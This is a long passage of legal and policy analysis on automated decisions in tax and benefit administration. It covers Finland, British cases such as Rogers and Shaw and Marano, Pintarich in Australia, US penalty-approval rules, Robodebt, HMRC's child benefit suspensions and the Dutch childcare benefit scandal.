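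Sakslin warned that if software had also made the original decision, a taxpayer might then have no right to a human at any stage. She added that the Data Protection Ombudsman doubted whether even an ordinary objection satisfied the GDPR, because the software has already processed the person's data by the time an official sees the case. The Ombudsman's doubt would undermine most automated tax assessments in Europe, and it is hard to reconcile with a right to contest a decision, which applies only once the decision has been made. Sakslin's warning matters less when the taxpayer wins, and she accepted that granting an objection does not endanger anyone's rights. It matters more when software gets a supplementary or new assessment wrong, since the taxpayer must object again to reach a person.

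She also questioned the cost argument. The draft estimated that the Tax Administration would need 872 more full-time staff if it could not automate the decisions in question. But officials could handle refusals of extra filing time, payment plans and suspensions of enforcement for individuals with only two more staff, at about 120,000 euros a year. Taxpayers cannot contest these refusals by an ordinary objection. Automating them saves too little to justify much loss of protection, even if the case for automating routine assessments is overwhelming.

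The general law gave authorities 18 months to adapt, so until the end of October 2024 they could continue existing automation that did not yet meet the new rules on remedies. Lahtinen (2024) notes in *Verovelvollisen oikeusturva automaattisessa päätöksentekoprosessissa* that rules for automated tax decisions became applicable only in 2023 and 2024, although the Tax Administration already used automation on a large scale. The public can now read on the *Automated decision-making* page of YTJ, the official business register, that the Tax Administration may decide tax matters partly or completely by automation, which meets part of the ombudsman's demand for openness.

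## Britain, Australia and the United States: acts that the law assigns to an official

Tax statutes often assign an act to a particular official. For example, an officer gives notice to file a return, a commissioner waives interest, or a supervisor approves a penalty. When computers took over such acts, taxpayers in Britain, Australia and the United States asked the courts whether this was lawful. The wording of the statutes seemed to require a person, whereas in Finland the ombudsman had objected that no statute let software decide.

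### The officer behind a British notice

Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, a person must file a tax return if "an officer of the Board" gives them notice to do so. The officer can be any staff member appointed by the heads of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. If the notice is invalid, the person has no duty to file, and HMRC cannot charge a penalty for filing late.

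In 2017 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals first, held in Khan Properties that a company's penalty was invalid because a computer had issued it and the statute required an authorised officer to do so. In 2018 the same tribunal cancelled the late-filing penalties of Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw because HMRC had not shown that an identified, "flesh and blood" officer had given them notice to file. Neither man had a lawyer, and neither had made this argument.

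HMRC appealed and won in December 2019. The Upper Tribunal's *[2019] UKUT 0406 (TCC)* (2019), usually known as Rogers and Shaw, holds that an officer must have authorised the notice but need not sign it or be named in it. The power to require a tax return belongs to HMRC officers and not, for example, to police constables, but an officer can decide who must file and leave the rest to a computer.

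Four HMRC officers described the process in witness statements, which the taxpayers did not dispute. A team of officers sets the criteria for who must file. A program then scans the database for people who meet them, and a few officers check 200 of the results by hand. HMRC sends digital notices itself and pays a contractor to send the paper ones. The tribunal found this sufficient because officers had set the criteria.

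The law therefore required a human to design the rule, but not to look at the taxpayer. The check of 200 cases is useful mainly for finding common errors. If the sample is random and the program wrongly selects one person in 20, the officers will almost certainly notice. If it wrongly selects one in 1,000, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing a mistake.

The Upper Tribunal also preserved a safeguard by rejecting HMRC's argument that a tribunal hearing an appeal against a penalty could not examine whether the notice to file was valid. Taxpayers have no separate right of appeal against the notice, and the time limit for judicial review will usually have passed before their return is late. HMRC must also prove that it served the notice. A computer record that it sent one is relatively weak evidence, and may not be enough if the taxpayer denies receiving it.

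Shaw's case shows that the dispute about officers had little to do with proportionality. He filled in his online return in December 2016 but missed the final step, submitting it. In early January he paid HMRC £146. When he finally submitted the return, it showed that he owed £145.60. By then he had penalties of £1,300, nearly nine times the tax: £100 for missing the deadline, £900 in daily penalties and £300 for being six months late. HMRC's automatic emails had gone to his spam folder. The tribunal found that he had no reasonable excuse, since he had filed online for ten years and should have noticed that no confirmation appeared. It did not consider whether the total was excessive.

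An official reviewing the file might have noticed the payment and telephoned him. But a paper letter ended the delay in November 2017, and he filed within days of receiving it. The daily penalties begin only when a return is three months late, so a paper letter sent by software in February could have saved him £1,200.

### Section 103 and the Marano case

On 31 October 2019, less than three weeks before the hearing, the Treasury minister Jesse Norman announced a law to confirm that HMRC's automated notices had always been valid. Taxation's *HMRC's use of automated functions confirmed* (2019) reports that he wanted the law to be retrospective to remove the risks that court challenges posed to revenue and to HMRC's operations. In June 2020 he told a parliamentary committee that the change would create no new charges or obligations, according to TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020).

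The result was section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which allows HMRC to do anything that an officer may do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Its examples include notices to file, corrections to returns, assessments and penalties. The law treats the section as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on this point before 11 March 2020.

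Section 103 is much broader than its German and Finnish counterparts because it reserves no cases for officials. In a note published with the announcement, HMRC defended automating routine tasks where individual decisions would be impractical or unnecessary, but Parliament did not write that restriction into the law. The law firm Travers Smith, in *Section 103* (2020), read the section as allowing HMRC to use artificial intelligence, potentially very widely and not always in the taxpayer's favour.

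Peter Marano's appeal tested the scope of the section. HMRC sent him a notice to file for the tax year 2012–13, and he missed the deadline. When he tried to file in 2017, HMRC used his figures to assess him for £5,744,219. Six days later it charged two late-filing penalties, each 5% of that sum, for a total of £574,422. HMRC's witness said the computer system had raised the penalties automatically. HMRC's evidence about the notice and the penalties was mainly computer records, and none of it showed that an officer had been involved.

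The First-tier Tribunal had inferred that officers must have designed the program, reasoning that otherwise someone had hacked HMRC or the computer was writing its own programs. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation, since HMRC might, for example, have used a contractor's computers, and nobody had explained who set the criteria. The Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal under the old law, but dismissed it because section 103 had made proof of an officer's involvement unnecessary.

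In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), Lady Justice Asplin reached the same conclusion in the Court of Appeal, and the other two judges agreed. Marano's lawyers argued that section 103 only lets officers use computers for administrative work after they have made the decision. Asplin replied that this reading would make the section almost pointless. HMRC now has to prove only that a notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute.

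There is a good argument for this result. Marano had received the notice, and an officer's signature would have given him no more information about his duty to file. If taxpayers could escape penalties just because HMRC gave weak evidence about its computers, those who challenged their penalties would do better than those who paid. The Upper Tribunal was also reluctant to make HMRC prove how its system worked in every appeal, when many penalties are small.

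But that proof had some value. In Rogers and Shaw, HMRC had to explain its process, including who wrote the criteria and how many cases officers checked. Four witness statements were enough, and HMRC could have reused or published them. Finland's formal decisions on introducing automation serve the same purpose without a hearing in each case. After Marano, a British taxpayer can still dispute the amount or plead a reasonable excuse, but has less chance of learning who approved the rule.

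Marano does not settle whether HMRC may remove humans altogether. Asplin stated that the case did not concern a process with no human involvement, and that HMRC can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. Both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves. She added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", which contradicts the reading in Travers Smith. A later court could depart from that remark, because it was not necessary to decide the case and she did not define artificial intelligence. But if HMRC used a machine-learned model to decide who owed a penalty, the taxpayer would have a serious argument that section 103 did not cover the decision.

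### Britain's new rule on automated decisions

Data protection law separately limits automated tax decisions. After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR in its own law, so HMRC still needed a law that authorised solely automated decisions about individuals. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, HMRC also had to tell the person in writing that software had made the decision, and the person then had a month to request a reconsideration or a new decision involving a human.

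The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, which generally barred significant decisions made by software alone, with four new articles that generally allow them. An organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase covers. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as the health data in a claim for the British tax allowance for blind people.

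The 2025 Act changes little for HMRC in practice. Data protection law no longer requires a specific authorising statute for most automated decisions, but it does not give HMRC any power it lacks under tax law. If section 103 does not authorise the use of artificial intelligence, the 2025 Act does not either. The Act matters to taxpayers mainly because it gives individuals, though not companies, a right to human intervention, which section 103 does not include.

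### Australia: the letter that was not a decision

British taxpayers challenged demands for money on the ground that no human official had made them, while the Australian tax office used a similar argument to avoid being bound by a letter that favoured the taxpayer.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February, it would "be all over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

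Celantano typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he did not read. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest up to that date. The tax alone was $821,762.75, so the offer would have settled the whole debt with about $17,000 in interest. Celantano later said the sentence about interest should not have been there. Pintarich sent the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

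The ATO continued to demand the interest. It refused a full waiver in May 2015, told Pintarich in August that the letter had been "issued in error", and waived a small part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the ATO had already waived the interest in its letter and could not decide the matter again.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000, and he was still considering the request months later. Because he had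 reached no conclusion on the interest, the letter was not a decision to waive it.

The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair, and that it could make official letters less reliable. They thought such cases would be rare, because an authority would usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect what an official had decided. The letter in this case also did not expressly mention the request for a waiver.

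Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have judged the act by how it appeared from the outside. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, was doing his ordinary job, and sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr compared the case to that of an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. That official has still made a decision, even if not the intended one. Otherwise, an authority could disown any letter by giving evidence of what its official was thinking.

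Kerr also thought that the majority's definition was becoming outdated. Government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk, with humans involved only on review, and in his view the legal concept of a decision had to allow for this. He doubted that mistakes like Celantano's would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend on each other.

Pintarich bore most of the cost. The interest outstanding in August 2015 was about $361,000, and the court ordered him to pay the ATO's legal costs. He had also taken out a loan. Kerr pointed out that the bank might have suffered too, because it had relied on a letter that understated its customer's debts when it lent him the money. The ATO received the tax promptly and kept its claim to nearly all the interest.

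Some facts weaken Pintarich's case. The interest arose because he had filed late, and statements of account sent in December and January, before he paid, showed that it was still accruing. His best alternative arguments were that the letter was a contract or that the ATO could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but he raised them only when the judges mentioned them during the appeal. The court refused to consider them because the ATO might have brought other evidence if he had raised them at the trial. A taxpayer who made these arguments from the start could do better.

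Kerr's view seems preferable for letters that an authority sends in its own name. The ATO chose the template, designed the system and could have required Celantano to read the result. Pintarich could do none of this. Making the authority bear the cost of such mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them, for example by programming the template not to mention a payout while a request to waive interest is pending.

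The majority's test also raises a difficulty when software works alone. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the judges adapted it from a case about a refugee tribunal, in which a human had clearly reached a conclusion. If every decision required a mental process, a fully automated assessment would not be a decision. The majority avoided this result by accepting that the test might not apply to every issue. Legislation can also settle the matter. Kerr cited Australia's business names law, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

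### Australian notices sent in bulk

The question of who decides arose again in 2026 over notices that make company directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax or pension contributions. The ATO issued more than 84,000 of these director penalty notices in the financial year 2024–25, or over 300 every working day. A tax specialist questioned how it could issue so many. The ATO replied that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes (Santhebennur, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, 5 November 2026). Jeremy Hirschhorn, one of its most senior officials, had told a parliamentary committee that the office had used "what would be described as AI for decades", but separately from its data matching.

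The two statements are compatible if the ATO uses AI to detect risks or answer questions and uses fixed rules to match records. But even if AI does not make the decisions, it does not follow that an official makes them. A rule-based program could find companies with overdue debts and issue 84,000 notices without AI, and the directors would want to know whether anyone had checked the debt. The committee was already examining alleged data-matching errors in letters about unpaid pension contributions. Santhebennur (2026) reports in *ATO's 'robo-tax ain't going to go away'* that the ATO had paused those letters by 24 November.

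Federal reform began in response to Robodebt, a scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by automated calculation. In 2023 the government accepted a recommendation to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and it consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they let computer programs make, or substantially help to make, with personal information. This will help people find out when software is involved, but it would not have helped Pintarich, who needed a rule that made the ATO honour its letter.

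### American penalties that nobody approves

In the United States, section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code requires an official's immediate supervisor to approve a penalty in writing. Congress added this rule in 1998 to stop Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agents from threatening unjustified penalties to make taxpayers settle. Certain charges for late filing and late payment are exempt, as is "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

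The Tax Court first explained this phrase in a published opinion in Walquist. Craig and Maria Walquist of Minnesota reported income of $94,114 for 2014 and then subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist. They also omitted $1,215 in unemployment benefits. IRS software compared the return with reports from third parties and sent a letter proposing $13,832 in tax and a 20% penalty of $2,766. The Walquists did not reply, and five weeks later the program issued a formal notice for the same amounts. No examiner had reviewed the penalty.

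Judge Lauber held that no supervisor had to approve the penalty. The full opinion in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019) gives several reasons. Arithmetic determined whether the penalty applied and how much it was, because it applies when the understatement of tax exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, and its rate is fixed. An agent cannot use a penalty as a bargaining chip if no agent has considered it. The statute also requires approval from the supervisor of the individual who proposed the penalty, and there is no such individual if a program proposed it. Lauber declined to work out who a computer's supervisor might be.

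This is a convincing reading of the statute, but Lauber's opinion also contains evidence for a human check. He notes in a footnote that the program had calculated tax on everything third parties had reported, without allowing for the $6,466 of income that remained on the return after the false deduction. IRS lawyers corrected this after the Walquists went to court, reducing the tax by $1,612 and the penalty by $322. A supervisor asked to approve the penalty might also have missed the error. People did find it, but they looked only because the Walquists had filed a petition. Most of that petition consisted of baseless arguments about lawful money, for which the court fined the couple $12,500.

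Other penalties soon came under the exception. In *152 TC No 8*, also from 2019, the US Tax Court applied it to a penalty that a computer had charged a small corporation for filing late. Such a penalty depends on dates and a fixed amount, much like the late-filing penalties in Britain and Finland.

A later case, reported in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, is harder to justify. It concerned a penalty under section 6721(e), which applies when someone intentionally disregards the duty to file certain reports, such as those on employees' wages. The taxpayer had not answered a letter, so a program determined the penalty, and the court followed Walquist. But silence does not prove intention, because people also fail to answer letters when they have moved, are ill or do not understand them. A program that infers intention from silence treats all of them as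 deliberate offenders. Camp (2023), in *Lesson From The Tax Court*, a commentary on another ruling about section 6721, describes the question of what counts as an automatically calculated penalty as surprisingly nuanced.

### Fewer people, fewer safeguards

The exception can end when a taxpayer replies. Under the IRS manual quoted in Walquist, if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the tax behind it, the supervisor of the employee who considers the reply must approve the penalty before the IRS issues its formal notice. For example, if two people receive identical letters proposing a $2,000 penalty and only one telephones to object, an employee will consider the objection and a supervisor must approve any penalty that remains, while the other person's penalty gets neither review.

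The IRS's final regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), followed on 23 December 2024. They define "automatically calculated through electronic means" in much the same way. The exception covers a penalty proposed in a computer-generated notice until the taxpayer disputes it and an employee considers the response.

The regulations also weaken the safeguard where people are involved. The Tax Court had generally required approval before the IRS sent the first letter giving the taxpayer a right to an administrative appeal. Mondaq's *Final regulations issued on penalty supervisory approval* reports that the supervisor may now approve as late as the day the IRS mails the formal notice of deficiency. An agent could therefore mention a penalty throughout the negotiations and get approval at the end, which is close to the practice Congress wanted to stop. Latham & Watkins'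 *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues* criticises the rules for requiring only a last-minute sign-off. Any writing intended as approval is enough, including an electronic one, according to EY (2025). Under that definition, the supervisor does not have to record what they checked.

Even so, if an examiner proposes a penalty and the supervisor forgets to approve it, the taxpayer can have the penalty cancelled, however well deserved. A penalty proposed by a program needs no approval, so the IRS can avoid a requirement it has often failed to meet by taking the examiner out of the process. The GDPR creates nearly the opposite incentive, since its extra rights apply only when software decides alone.

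The American exception has a rationale, because Congress designed the safeguard to stop officials from threatening people to get a settlement, which software does not do. But software has other faults, such as repeating the same miscalculation in every similar case, and section 6751(b) does not replace the supervisor with a safeguard against these. A commentary in Tax Notes warns that Walquist could harm many poor taxpayers. They are less likely to have an adviser who will answer the first letter, and a penalty stays automatic if nobody answers.

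Requiring a supervisor to sign every computer-generated penalty would probably do little for taxpayers, because of automation bias. It would be better for the IRS to have examiners review a random sample of the unanswered cases, as German tax offices do with returns that pass their filter, and to try a second way of reaching people before treating their silence as agreement. When a penalty depends on intent, an examiner should look at the evidence in each case, because neither a sample nor a second attempt at contact can establish what a particular person intended.

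## Australia and Britain: debts and stopped payments based on unchecked data

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. In 2025 HMRC, which pays child benefit as well as collecting tax, stopped payments to almost 24,000 British claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. In both countries, experienced officials used to compare the data with other evidence before anyone lost money, but the authorities cut back this step when they expanded their checks. Robodebt used only division and subtraction, and HMRC searched for people who seemed to have flown out and not come back; neither used a machine-learned model.

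### Averaging a year's income

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report to the welfare agency, Centrelink. But the tax office holds employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the income a person had reported, it treated the difference as income the person had probably hidden.

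Suppose a shop assistant earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports an income of zero. Her income for the year is $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights.

| Dollars per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 1,000 | 0 |
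| Income reported to Centrelink | No claim | 0 |
| Averaged income | 500 | 500 |
| Apparently hidden income | – | 500 |

She now seems to have hidden 6,500 dollars of income. If, for illustration, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 dollars a fortnight, Centrelink appears to have overpaid her by 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in all, even though she was entitled to all the benefit she received.

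Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who works all summer and studies all winter would appear to earn wages all year.

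The tax office's figure was still a reasonable basis for choosing whom to ask. Some people had failed to report their wages, and a large difference between the two records was a sign of this. But the annual figure could not show what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, which was the fact the law required.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, officials had to establish that a debt existed. According to extracts from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers contacted recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could rely on the tax office's figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

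The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the new procedure. Software sent the person a letter saying that the two records differed and asking them to confirm or update their income. If they did not explain the difference by the deadline, the software calculated the debt as if they had earned the tax office's figure in equal fortnightly amounts, and sent them a debt notice. The government could then take the money from their bank account or tax refund and add a penalty. Many people had trouble finding payslips and bank statements because some of the debts went back to 2010–11.

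Although no statute had reversed the burden of proof, the data match did so in practice, because a difference between two records became a debt unless the person disproved it. Tax authorities constantly ask people for evidence, and this is not unfair in itself, since the person may be the only one who knows why the records differ. But here the department had the power to ask employers for pay records, while a former shop assistant would have had to persuade her old manager to search the files.

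The procedure also treated silence as confirmation. Deanna Amato did not reply because Centrelink was writing to her old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government raised a debt of A$2,754, added a penalty and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt.

### Why it took four years to stop

Amato sued. In September 2019 the government recalculated her debt as A$1.48, but the case continued, and on 27 November the government consented to a court declaration that the original debt was invalid. The court explained that there was "no probative material" to show that the average reflected her actual income, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

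In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Yet the proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no change in the law was necessary. By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not change the scheme or appeal to a court, which could have settled the question.

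An outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman also failed, concluding in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people.

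This history counts against the view that an automated decision is legitimate if people can contest it. Recipients could contest their debts, and some won. But each win cancelled only one debt, and the software kept producing others by the same method. A right to object protects people who do not use it only if someone must also correct the rule behind the decision. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), therefore recommended that the welfare agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases raising significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions.

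By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, roughly in place of interest. In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings.

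The inquiry also made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Legal and administrative costs bring the total to as much as A$548.5 million. People the government wrongly took money from can accept a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

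### HMRC and the missing return journeys

Child benefit normally goes only to people who live in the United Kingdom. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it depends on parents to report that they have moved abroad. To find parents who had moved without reporting it, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

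*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains why this was weak evidence. Airlines supply the data before departure, so the records include people who cancelled their trip or missed the flight. The match covered only flights, so people seemed never to have returned if they flew to France and came home by ferry, or flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

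In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked payroll tax records before opening an enquiry. If a claimant was still working in the United Kingdom, HMRC kept paying the benefit. The check required some judgement, because a pension or a director's salary can continue after a person has moved abroad.

HMRC moved this check to the end of the process when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, a change staff had agreed at a workshop that May. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. But HMRC's head emphasised to MPs that the aim was to "streamline the process", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

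Two other changes made the problem worse. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. As a result, some enquiries concerned children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also sent people a 14-page letter with 73 questions.

In both the pilot and the expansion, HMRC suspended the benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and gave the claimant a month to prove residence. It usually asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A mother who had cancelled her holiday had no return ticket to send. As in Australia, the authority was asking people to disprove its inference when it could have found much of the evidence itself. The National Audit Office gives these results as of April 2026:

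| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed as eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 |

In the expansion, HMRC thus cleared 14,156 claimants, or 59%, after it had stopped their money. An earlier count was higher. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that by January 2026 HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants to be non-compliant, and another 5,600 had not responded. HMRC ends the benefit of people who do not reply, so these people probably account for much of the later figure of 9,010. Some of them may have moved house within Britain rather than emigrated. HMRC may also have cleared some people who had emigrated, because it eventually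 let claimants confirm their residence by telephone without documents.

HMRC reacted much faster than the Australian government. After calls from claimants increased in October 2025, it stopped opening enquiries, apologised, and ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It offered compensation for financial loss or distress, but by April 2026 it had paid a total of only £3,200 to 51 people.

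When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It brought back the payroll check at the start, added ferry and rail data, excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to the Republic, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It began with 50 new cases a week, compared with more than 5,000 in one week of the previous October.

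### Which safeguard would have stopped each scheme

Robodebt's main fault was its inference from averaged income. An official who divided 13,000 dollars by 26 by hand would have reached the same wrong result, and the first version listed by Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". About 202,000 members of the class action received nothing in 2021 because their final debts were based on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence rather than on this inference, even though a computer-generated letter had often prompted them to send that evidence. The judge thought their claims would probably fail.

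Under Robodebt, the department asked people for information before raising a debt, but this chance to comment did not prevent the unlawful debts. The scheme lacked a rule that nobody owes money until the department has evidence of their income in the fortnights concerned. Software could have applied that rule by blocking any debt notice based only on an annual figure. An official could then have asked the employer for the missing records, as officials used to do. This would have produced fewer debts and cost more per debt, but the government had no right to the extra revenue from skipping this step.

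Experts disagree about how much to blame the technology. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) treats the scheme as a warning about automated decision-making, though it looks to ethics and accountability within institutions for the remedy. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. She is right about the cause, but automation made the consequences much worse. If officials had still handled each file, the department could not have raised so many debts so quickly, and some of them might have objected to the method.

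The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that automated decisions come with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of the process, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. Publication would have been particularly useful in this case, because anyone who understood the benefit rules could have seen the mistake in the averaging. The commission did not recommend a ban on automated decisions. It wanted human attention mainly at the collection stage, where staff should consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and generally pause recovery while the person disputes it.

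HMRC's inference was much better than Robodebt's when used only to choose which claimants to question. Even on the lower figure, 38% of the people HMRC investigated were ineligible. HMRC also believed it had a legal basis for the suspensions, because child benefit law gives it discretion to act when eligibility is in doubt. Its serious mistake was to stop payments before hearing from the claimants.

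Most of the criticism concerned the missing payroll check, but restoring it would have protected only 5,327 of the 14,156 people whom HMRC later cleared. The other 8,829 would still have lost their benefit for a time. HMRC used the check in its pilot, which it considered a success, but 39% of the people whose payments it suspended in the pilot were eligible.

Asking people before suspending their payments would have protected everyone who replied in time, at little cost. An extra month of benefit for a first child, at about £27 a week, is roughly £117. Paying that to all 9,010 people found ineligible would have cost just over £1 million if each had one child, compared with the £60 million that HMRC expects to save from these cases. HMRC could also have tried to reclaim the extra month from anyone who had left the country. The immediate suspensions therefore fail the test of necessity, because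 a milder measure would have achieved almost as much.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each suspension. If so, the legal safeguards for fully automated decisions did not apply. But the temporary staff stopped payments without first checking the payroll records or hearing from the claimants. An official in that position can do little more than pass on the result of the data match. Officials also took part in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal without preventing the harm.

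## The Netherlands: childcare benefit recoveries with officials in the process

The Dutch tax administration pays benefits as well as collecting tax. One of them, childcare benefit, covers part of what parents pay for a nursery, after-school care or a childminder. A department called Toeslagen ("Benefits") pays an advance based on the parents' estimate of their income and hours of care. After the year ends, it sets the final amount and reclaims any overpayment.

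For years the department reclaimed far more than the excess. It demanded thousands or tens of thousands of euros from parents who had made small mistakes or whose childminding agency had cheated, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The department used a machine-learned model to select applications, which officials then examined. Many accounts of the scandal blame an algorithm, but the size of the demands came from a reading of the law that applied regardless of how a parent had come to the department's attention.

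### How the model scored applications

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the model the department used for childcare and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, rule-based software calculated what each household should get and prepared a draft decision. The model then gave each draft a risk score from 0 to 1.

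Staff had trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Those applications might show, for example, that mistakes were more common when the childcare was over ten kilometres from the family's home. A small parental contribution often raised the model's score. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), staff put the number at 100 applications a month. The department said that, in principle, it checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores. The ministry adds that the number depended on how many officials were free, so a parent's chance of a check varied with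 staffing as well as risk.

Selection held back the payment before any official opened the file. New applicants could wait a month, sometimes several, for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. Under the reasoning of the later SCHUFA ruling, a court might well treat the score behind such a delay as an automated decision, even though an official decided what happened next.

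### What the officials did not know

The officials saw neither the score nor the characteristics behind it. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

Officials who were not told what had raised a family's score could not ask about it. Suppose the score was high because the nursery was 40 kilometres from the family's home. A mother who worked next door to the nursery could have explained this in one telephone call, but an official who did not know that distance mattered would have had to go through her contracts, invoices and bank statements instead. There is still a reason to withhold the score, since an official who sees 0.95 may expect to find fraud.

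The ministry admits that the department wrongly cut people's benefits when they did not send documents, or when the department failed to record the documents properly. The department also sometimes lost evidence. These errors may have affected the model, because the department used the officials' findings as new training examples. If an official marked an honest application as incorrect because a bank statement had gone missing, the model would have learned to rate applications from similar families as more likely to be incorrect.

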